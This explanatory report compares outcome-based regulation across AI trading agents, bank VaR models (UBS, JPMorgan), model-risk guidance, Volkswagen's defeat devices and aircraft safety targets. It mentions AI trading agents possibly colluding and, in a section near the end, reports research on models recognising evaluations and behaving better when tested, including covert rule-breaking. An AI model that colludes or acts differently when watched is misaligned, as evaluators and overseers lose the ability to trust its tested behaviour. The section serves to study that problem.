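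The Bank of England is more worried about many agents acting together. In June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison, and that they might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that agents might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month also examined agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

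Suppose 40 firms each let an AI agent sell up to $50 million of one company's shares in an hour. All the agents read the same false report of fraud and sell as much as they can. Together they sell $2 billion and the price collapses, but every firm has stayed within its limits. The US rule sets duties for each broker, so it does little about their combined selling. The European rules require that an algorithm not contribute to disorderly trading, but a firm can't test its agent against 39 others it has never seen. Exchanges can pause trading when prices move too far, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the rush to sell.

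The Bank has also explored "kill switches" for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). European rules already require every algorithmic trading firm to have one for its own orders. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and at Citigroup only the trader realised there was anything to cancel. If many firms used theirs at once, they would also withdraw their offers to buy when sellers needed them most.

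## Bank risk models, from trading losses to generative AI

Limits on orders protect a bank from accidental trades, but a bank can lose far more on positions it holds deliberately. Regulators therefore require banks to have capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors do. Riskier positions require more capital, so someone has to measure the risk.

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national regulators that agrees on common standards, allowed banks to measure the risk of their trading positions with their own models. The rule left much of the design to the bank, but the model's loss estimate had to be high enough to cover the actual loss on 99% of days, and supervisors would check. Neither the Safeguards Rule nor the Market Access Rule has such a definite test.

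### The 99% test

The estimate, known as value at risk (VaR), is the amount that a bank's losses should stay within over a set period, at a set level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100, but VaR doesn't measure how much more it could lose on that day.

For capital purposes, a bank used a ten-day VaR and multiplied it by at least three. A VaR of $100 million therefore meant roughly $300 million of capital. This gave banks a reason to prefer models that produced low numbers, so the Committee added a "backtest", which it describes in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996):

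1. Each day, the bank records its one-day VaR at 99%.
2. It compares that figure with its next trading result. A loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception.
3. Every quarter, it counts the exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days.
4. The count determines the multiplier for its capital.

A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, or 1% of 250 trading days. But chance can make a good model look bad in a given year, or a bad one look good, so the Committee divided the results into three zones. The table gives the probability of each result for a correct model and for one whose estimates hold on only 98% of days.

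| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for a 98% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A correct model has a 10.8% chance of landing outside the green zone by chance alone, while a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 44% chance of staying inside it. The Basel Committee acknowledged that no single threshold could avoid both kinds of error, but preferred an imperfect test to "a purely judgmental standard".

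It also put the burden of proof on the bank in the yellow zone, where the multiplier should normally rise unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic. On paper, this avoids the weakness in the supervision of Citigroup's trading controls, because a bank with a bad model must hold more capital before any disaster.

### Sixteen exceptions in one quarter

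The technology shift in this case was financial. In the years before 2007, banks built large holdings of securities backed by US subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. They often divided the payments from a pool of mortgages into slices, and the safest slices got top credit ratings. Many of these products had existed only while house prices were rising, so their price histories gave little indication of what would happen when house prices fell.

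Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of such securities, and their price has never fallen by more than 0.1% in a day. A model fitted to those prices will estimate the worst likely daily loss at about $10 million. Then homeowners begin to default in large numbers, and the price falls by 2% in a day. The bank loses $200 million, twenty times the model's estimate.

The Swiss bank UBS reported 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. A correct model would average less than one a quarter, and ten in a year is enough for the red zone. Credit Suisse had seven that quarter, after two in the first half of the year.

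These were UBS's first exceptions since 1998. If each day is independent, a correct model has less than one chance in 100 million of going eight years without an exception. Almost certainly, then, either UBS's VaR had been too high for ordinary days, or fees and other income had hidden some of the losses, a distortion the Committee had warned about in 1996. The backtest penalises a bank only for having too many exceptions, so a bank could pass it for years while its model missed the risk that mattered most.

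UBS recognised the extent of its subprime exposure only in August 2007, and the Swiss banking regulator later investigated why (SFBC, *UBS Subprime Report*, 2008). The exceptions occurred in the same quarter, so the test gave little or no advance warning. UBS wrote down its subprime holdings by $18.7 billion in 2007 and reported another $19 billion of writedowns in the first quarter of 2008 (*UBS report lists failures in risk management*).

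The rule covered the new securities in banks' trading portfolios without amendment, and the compliance test did eventually detect a problem. The standard was the weak part. Regulators wanted banks to survive bad markets, but they required only an estimate of losses that held on 99 days out of 100, and banks fail because of losses on the remaining day. The zones also depend on the number of exceptions, not their size, so five losses just above VaR raise the multiplier more than four losses of twenty times VaR. The maximum penalty raises capital by only a third, which helps little if a bank's model is wrong by a factor of twenty.

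The Committee had anticipated part of this. Its 1996 document states that no VaR model is immune to a change in how markets behave, because all of them rely on the past. It also allowed supervisors, in extraordinary circumstances, to excuse a bank in the red zone if a "major regime shift" had caused all its exceptions. That is a fair way to judge the bank's modellers but a poor way to protect depositors, since the bank needs more capital whether or not its modellers were to blame.

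### JPMorgan changes its model

UBS's model failed because markets changed, but in JPMorgan's 2012 case the bank itself changed the model. The Senate inquiry gives the fullest account. Senator Carl Levin, who led it, summarised the findings in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter to bank regulators supporting stricter rules.

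The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. This total, in which riskier assets count for more, determines how much capital a bank must hold. Selling enough of the portfolio to comply would have cost $400 million or more, so traders in London instead bought new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. Between January and March 2012 the portfolio's face value tripled to $157 billion.

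The growing positions pushed the office's VaR over its limit. Analysts argued that the VaR model was too conservative. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a Senate staff report quoted by Common Dreams (2013), says the bank "hurriedly adopted" another model while still in breach. According to the think tank Demos, the new model went live on 26 January, although staff still had to type in each day's trades by hand. Reported VaR immediately fell by 50%, though the bank's holdings had not changed. At the end of March, the bank reported a VaR of $67 million for the office, only $3 million more than a quarter earlier. By December, the portfolio had lost more than $6.2 billion.

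The people at JPMorgan who wanted a lower number had a say in how the bank calculated it, and they adopted the new method when they most needed relief from the old one. This wasn't necessarily manipulation, since the analysts may have believed that the old model overstated risk, as UBS's probably had on ordinary days. An April 2013 article, republished by the campaign group Better Markets as *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, counted at least four VaR models for the portfolio since January 2012. A backtest needs a year of results, so it is a weak check on a model that changes every few months.

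JPMorgan used the halved figure for its internal limit and its reports to investors. Regulators let banks use a different VaR model for capital, and Levin objected in his letter that multiple models complicate oversight "for no apparent gain".

For its capital calculations, the bank also estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. At the end of February this estimate jumped to $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed it as "garbage". Levin writes that heeding it would have prevented the very large trades of late March. This makes it hard to blame the whole episode on the limits of modelling.

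### Stressed measures and floors

Regulators responded to 2008 mainly by relying less on ordinary days and on banks' own models. The 2009 package known as Basel 2.5 added a stressed VaR. The bank applies price changes from a past crisis, such as 2008, to its current portfolio, and must hold capital against that result too. In the earlier example, a stressed model would include days when mortgage securities fell by 2%. But stressed VaR still depends on a crisis that has already happened, and a product invented since then has no price data from that crisis.

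Basel's later standard for market risk replaces VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Two banks can have the same VaR of $10 million although one loses $12 million on a typical very bad day and the other loses $200 million. Expected shortfall distinguishes between them. It is harder to check, however, because an average of rare losses depends on a handful of days, and the backtest still counts exceptions to VaR. (Aircraft regulators have the same difficulty with failures that are far rarer.)

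Regulators also applied the test to individual trading desks, so the whole bank's results are less likely to mask a bad model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers these backtests and which risks a bank may model. Whether a bank may model a risk depends largely on whether there are enough real prices to base the model on, and the mortgage securities had too few.

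The bluntest fix is the output floor, which the Committee agreed on in 2017. A bank that uses its own models must count risk-weighted assets equal to at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $40 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Countries are still phasing in parts of these changes.

The floor puts a prescriptive rule beneath an outcome-based one. Regulators write the formulas, so a bank cannot halve its risk-weighted assets by switching to a new model. But the formulas are crude and can go out of date, as any prescriptive rule can. A bank with an accurate model may have to hold more capital than its risks justify, and once the floor applies, the bank has less reason to improve its model. The events of 2007 suggest that the floor is worth these drawbacks, since the alternative was a test that a bank could pass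 for eight years before losing billions. Levin's letter recommends going further, with standardised models and less discretion for banks.

### SR 11-7 and "effective challenge"

Banks use models for much more than calculating capital, such as deciding who gets a loan and spotting payments that look fraudulent. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance covering all these models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017.

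SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It called for banks to validate each model by examining whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with what happened, such as by backtesting.

SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who know enough to find a model's flaws, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The guidance was less than ten months old when JPMorgan switched its VaR model, and the OCC, which had helped to write it, was the bank's main supervisor. JPMorgan had informed critics, but they lacked the power to stop the trades. The head of the bank's quantitative research office, for example, defended the $6.3 billion estimate when the investment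 office questioned it.

The guidance adapted well to machine learning. It defined a model by what it did with data, so it covered neural networks that estimate the chance of default as well as older statistical formulas. Banks can compare outputs with outcomes in much the same way for both. If a fraud detector marks 1,000 payments as 60% likely to be fraudulent, investigators should find that about 600 were.

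Examining the design was harder, because a machine-learning system may combine thousands of variables with no economic theory to explain why. Banks can partly address this by using tools that estimate how much each variable contributes, or by comparing the system with a simpler model. Frequent retraining can also make a validation out of date, so one done in March may not apply to the system the bank uses in June.

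### What generative AI changes

Generative AI makes SR 11-7's definition of a model harder to apply. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and draft a recommendation for each. If the draft puts the chance of default at 7%, the system has produced a quantitative estimate and SR 11-7 would seem to have applied. If the draft only recommends refusing the loan, it is less clear whether SR 11-7 would have applied, although both drafts may have the same effect on the applicant.

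Validation is harder too. The bank can check the 7% against later defaults, but it can't check a paragraph of advice until someone decides what counts as a mistake. The same application may produce different drafts on different days. The supplier may replace the underlying model without involving the bank, and may not disclose the data it was trained on. Even a test on old loans can mislead, because the training data may include news of which companies later failed.

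On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps validation and effective challenge. It narrows the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory. It still covers machine learning that is neither generative nor agentic, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

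The old definition arguably covered at least some uses of generative AI, and the agencies deliberately left them out of the new one, so the rule's scope did not fail here as the Online Safety Act's did. The agencies' reason was rapid change, yet broad, outcome-based guidance is supposed to handle rapid change better than detailed rules do.

The exclusion is defensible, because guidance written for credit scores could lead banks to spend months validating a tool that drafts internal emails. Regulators had already found people reading the old text too strictly. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. The 2026 bulletin also announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

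The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the ordinary expectations about risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of generative AI, despite the exclusion. Even for the models it covers, the new guidance is not strict. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The exclusion did cost banks a specific account of how to manage a generative system well. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that they must deal with the risks anyway.

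### Examiners get their own instructions

Supervisors examined banks' use of AI without settled guidance. By June, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

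The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excluded, so specific federal instructions again cover those systems, though only one of the three agencies has issued them.

The OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise them, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Under the April guidance, the payment program would probably not count as a model. The November approach should last longer, because a bank can replace the technology behind a payment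 system without changing the damage that a wrong payment does.

The framework is much more specific about what it covers than about what banks should do. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no enforceable requirements. The framework suggests that banks adapt their validation to systems that change constantly or give varying answers, and that they monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

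Opinion is divided on whether this is enough. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Federal agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Harker's argument is more convincing for agents that make payments than for those that give customers financial advice. An examiner can ask a bank to count an agent's wrong payments and set a limit on them, much as the Basel Committee did with trading losses. For financial advice, regulators would first have to agree on what counts as an exception.

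## Diesel emission limits and software that recognised the test

Unlike banks, which could adopt a risk model that gave them a convenient figure, carmakers cannot choose how regulators measure exhaust. The regulator sets a limit on each pollutant and prescribes the test, and the manufacturer decides how to design a car that passes. Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, calls an emissions limit a "paradigmatic example" of a performance standard. The limit is a number that a laboratory can measure, and it is closely tied to the goal of clean air.

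### The limit and the laboratory

The US limit at issue was for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog. A manufacturer could certify some models above the standard and others below it, as long as the cars it sold in a model year averaged no more than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

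To check a car model, a laboratory put one on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds, called the FTP-75 cycle, while instruments analysed the exhaust. Two other cycles simulated aggressive driving and hot days with the air conditioning on.

A fixed test cycle treats every car alike, and any laboratory can repeat it. But it is only a sample of driving, and manufacturers know the sample in advance. This mattered less when engines were controlled mechanically, because an engine tuned to be clean in the test tended to be fairly clean in similar driving elsewhere. An engine computer can switch settings from moment to moment, so a car's emissions in the test may be a poor guide to its emissions on the road.

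US regulators had faced this problem before Volkswagen. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), the engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to favour responsiveness over clean exhaust. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998 and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest enforcement settlement up to then. Yet a decade later the EPA was still certifying diesel cars on published laboratory cycles.

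### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US emission limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. So they wrote software that recognised the published driving cycles. When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls fully and the car met the limit. Otherwise it cut the controls back substantially, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

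The company sold such cars from model years 2009 to 2016. Around 2012 some of them developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they refined the software so that cars would spend less time in that mode. They told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

### Three cars on the road

The evidence that exposed the software came from outside the regulatory agencies. European researchers had found that diesel cars' NOx emissions averaged four to seven times the limit on particular road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, then paid West Virginia University to test whether diesel cars in the United States did the same.

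Thompson and colleagues tested three cars from the 2012 and 2013 model years, fitting each with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while the car drives in ordinary traffic. The five routes covered a motorway near Los Angeles, a climb towards Mount Baldy, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. California's certification laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official test cycle. The report does not name the makes in its results, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

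| Car | How it removed NOx | Official cycle in the laboratory (limit about 0.043 g/km) | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a Volkswagen | A trap that stores NOx and periodically breaks it down | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B, a Volkswagen | Urea injected into the exhaust | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times it on hills |

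Car C mostly kept to the limit on the same routes with the same kind of technology as car B, which weakens the defence that car B exceeded the limit because real roads are harder on a car than a laboratory. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have produced less NOx than a cold start. Car B averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, but its equipment was evidently capable of meeting the limit, since its emissions fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

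But car C's result on hills is a reason not to treat every gap as fraud. Thompson and colleagues had measured a discrepancy without establishing its cause, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars. California's regulator and the EPA ran their own tests to find the cause and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The Justice Department says company staff responded for over 18 months with data and presentations that suggested innocent technical faults.

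### Penalties and the ban on defeat devices

About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Two settlements from 2016 had already cost it $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The US total of $20 billion comes to about $34,000 per car. Worldwide, the company admitted that 11 million vehicles had the software and has paid over €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

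Relative to the harm to the company's own business, these penalties were far heavier than those for Knight Capital or Citigroup, but they came after seven years of sales. A penalty, however large, may not deter a firm that expects nobody to measure its cars' emissions on the road.

Regulators could punish carmakers for the software without new legislation because both US and EU law already banned "defeat devices". The EU ban is in Articles 3(10) and 5(2) of a 2007 regulation (One Essex Court, *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation*, 2026). It covers any element of a car's design that senses speed, temperature or any other parameter in order to alter the emission controls, and that makes them less effective in normal use. This wording is broad enough to cover both mechanical switches and code, so it applied to software that the precise laboratory test had failed to catch.

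The ban's broad wording has led to a long argument about what else it covers. A car might, for example, weaken its exhaust cleaning whenever the air is colder than 15°C. The laboratory is always warmer than that, so the car passes the test but pollutes for much of a northern winter. Its software responds to the temperature, not to the test itself. If the ban is judged by effects in normal use, the car probably breaks it, unless the manufacturer can show that it needs the setting to protect the engine. The car is probably lawful if the ban applies only to software that recognises a test.

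In July 2026 the High Court in London took the narrower view, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants. Lady Justice Cockerill held that a defeat device must detect the test and have the purpose of making emission controls work better during it than on the road, according to Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026). The trial covered 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers, and the judge rejected most of the main allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). But she found unlawful test-recognition devices in some Peugeot, Citroën and Mercedes vehicles, though she was not persuaded that the Mercedes device affected NOx in practice.

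Leigh Day (2026), a firm representing claimants, objects that the judge declined to follow several major rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which leaves the same words with different meanings in Britain and much of Europe. Both sides were considering appeals after the ruling. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes argued at a later hearing on the consequences that drivers had lost nothing and that it owed them nothing. The cars in dispute date from roughly 2009 to 2016, so some manufacturers learned what the ban required of them a decade or more after building the cars.

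### Testing on the road

The fix was to test cars outside the laboratory. Volkswagen's US settlement required it to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it. The EU went further and made a road test part of the approval of every new model. Its member states voted for the first version in May 2015, months before the scandal broke, but that version only required manufacturers to report results, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules. Binding limits followed in September 2017.

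Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the European Commission multiplied the existing limit (80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for diesel cars) by a "conformity factor".

| Stage | Applies from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d | January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e | September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

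The Commission had originally set the second factor at 1.5, or 120 mg/km, but lowered it before it took effect.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid argued in court that the Commission had no right to relax a limit that legislators had set, and at first they won. *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the limit was an essential element of the law and already applied to real driving. The court added that an allowance this large made it impossible to tell from a road test whether a car met the Euro 6 standard.

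The Commission asked legislators to approve the factors, but they could not agree. The European Parliament wanted to abolish them by the end of September 2022, while national governments insisted that portable equipment was still too inaccurate. The appeal court then dismissed the cities' case without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the road-test rules did not directly concern the cities, because rules on selling cars do not stop a city from restricting traffic.

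The factor still fell to 1.10. *Euro 6e* (Dornoff, 2022), an ICCT summary of the changes, attributes the cut to the first judgment and to a study of measurement error by the Commission's research centre. Better instruments may explain some of the fall from 2.1, but it is hard to believe that measurement error ever justified letting cars emit more than twice the limit. The 2.1 factor more plausibly served to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

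### How real emissions have changed

DieselNet credits the road test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust NOx controls, and reports that compliance has greatly increased "under most operating conditions". Dornoff also considers the test successful at cutting real emissions, and notes that it became the model for a United Nations regulation. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since the EU introduced a new laboratory cycle in the same year and manufacturers had just seen Volkswagen pay billions. But the road test directly addressed the gap left by the old cycle.

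A road test counts only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and until recently cars could emit 60% more on a day between 30°C and 35°C. The Euro 6e changes removed that allowance from 2025 for new models. They also required cars to signal when they are using a special engine-protection mode, and manufacturers to help independent groups run road tests. If such a group finds a breach, the authorities must follow the same procedure as if they had found it themselves, a standing that West Virginia University did not have in 2014. But Dornoff complains that the same amendment cut the information manufacturers must publish about their cars, and that the public still cannot use the Commission's central database of that information.

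Plug-in hybrids opened a similar gap for carbon dioxide. They can run on battery or petrol, so their official emissions figures depend on an assumption about how often drivers charge them. That assumption was much too optimistic, and an official figure could be too low by a factor of more than two without anyone cheating. Dornoff calculates that one BMW model, officially rated at about 45 grams per kilometre, would be rated at 96 under the correction that began in 2025 and about 122 under a further one planned for 2027.

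Exhaust limits also do not cover particles from brakes and tyres, which electric cars produce too. The EU's Euro 7 rules set the first legal limits on these particles and have applied to newly approved models since 29 November 2026, according to The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026).

### AI models that recognise an evaluation

Researchers who test AI models face a related problem, which some compare with Volkswagen's software. Before release, developers and outside evaluators test models in artificial situations to learn whether they would deceive users or help with dangerous tasks. If a model can tell that a situation is artificial, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

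*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate an evaluation as more test-like than a real conversation 83% of the time. A human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since then.

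Recognising a test is harmless if it doesn't change how the model behaves, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it sometimes does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than better conduct, though the experiments do not settle how much.

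The Volkswagen comparison is limited because Volkswagen's cheating was intentional. Its engineers deliberately wrote the software, managers approved it, and staff lied about it. An AI model can learn the difference between tests and real use from its training data without any engineer intending it. Investigators may then find no incriminating emails and no code that switches the behaviour on. A ban on AI "defeat devices" that required a deliberate purpose, as the London court's reading suggests, could miss the problem entirely. A ban based on effects in normal use could cover it, but would also make developers liable for something they may not know how to detect or remove.

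The fix is also harder to apply to AI. A diesel car emits NOx on every trip, so a few hours of testing on ordinary roads can reveal a large breach. Developers can also watch how a model behaves in ordinary use, and that may work well for common faults. But the failures that worry AI researchers most could be so rare that months of observation would reveal none, and so serious that waiting for the first would be unacceptable.

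## Aircraft safety targets, from mechanical controls to software

The central safety rule for large airliners is arguably one of the best examples of an outcome-based rule that has outlasted the technology of its day. It addresses failures that are too rare to appear in tests and too serious to wait for, a problem aircraft regulators have worked on for decades. The rule requires that a catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. That figure dates from the Concorde programme of the 1960s. It now applies to aircraft that pilots control through computers, and regulators intend to keep it for machine learning.

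### Where one in a billion comes from

The target applies to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft and the people aboard, such as losing control of the nose's movement up and down, whichever part caused them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts these effects by severity. The table gives the limits from its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

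| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

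The same guidance explains how British regulators arrived at the last figure:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

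In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

All three inputs are round numbers, and the third was chosen mostly for convenience. A modern airliner with highly connected systems could have more than 100 such conditions. The limit is also a rate, so it permits more accidents as people fly more. If one type of airliner flies 100 million hours in its lifetime, a single failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever happening, and 100 of them would cause ten crashes on average.

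The FAA also defines an extremely improbable failure in words, and this definition is stricter than the numerical one: nobody expects the failure to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. The FAA tells manufacturers that a calculation below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It has kept the old numbers because safety in service has been acceptable, which is a better reason for them than the original arithmetic.

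The target works alongside a second principle, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. An engineer can often check this from a diagram, without knowing any failure rates. A rudder that depends on one bolt violates the principle even if the manufacturer has never seen such a bolt snap.

### From cables to computers

In older airliners, cables, rods and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to those surfaces. Concorde had an early analogue version, and the Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire to airliners in 1988.

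The target did not need to change, because losing control of the nose is catastrophic whether the cause is a broken cable or a failed computer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also plans to apply the same target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the helicopter magazine Vertical.

Showing compliance was harder. For hardware, engineers can combine the failure rates of separate parts. If each of three flight computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. Engineers can reasonably assume independence when the computers are in separate boxes with separate power supplies.

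Software doesn't wear out, but a design error is present in every copy from the first flight. If all three computers run the same program and receive the same unusual combination of speed, altitude and sensor readings, they will all produce the same error at once, and the trillion-hour figure will not apply.

### How many hours of testing would be enough

Manufacturers could try to measure the software's failure rate directly. If a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). After n hours of testing with no failures, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

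A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 per hour. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

| What is running | Hours per year | Years to reach 3 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 test rigs, day and night | 87,600 | About 34,000 |
| 1,000 airliners, 3,000 hours a year each | 3 million | 1,000 |
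| 10,000 airliners, 3,000 hours a year each | 30 million | 100 |

Even these figures are optimistic. They assume that no failure occurs in all that time and that test conditions match real flights. They also assume that nobody changes the software, because a new version strictly needs a new count. And the last two rows describe passengers flying on the system before anyone has shown that it meets the target. (The same arithmetic applies to the numerical risk limits that some people propose for AI.)

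In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy of the system would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

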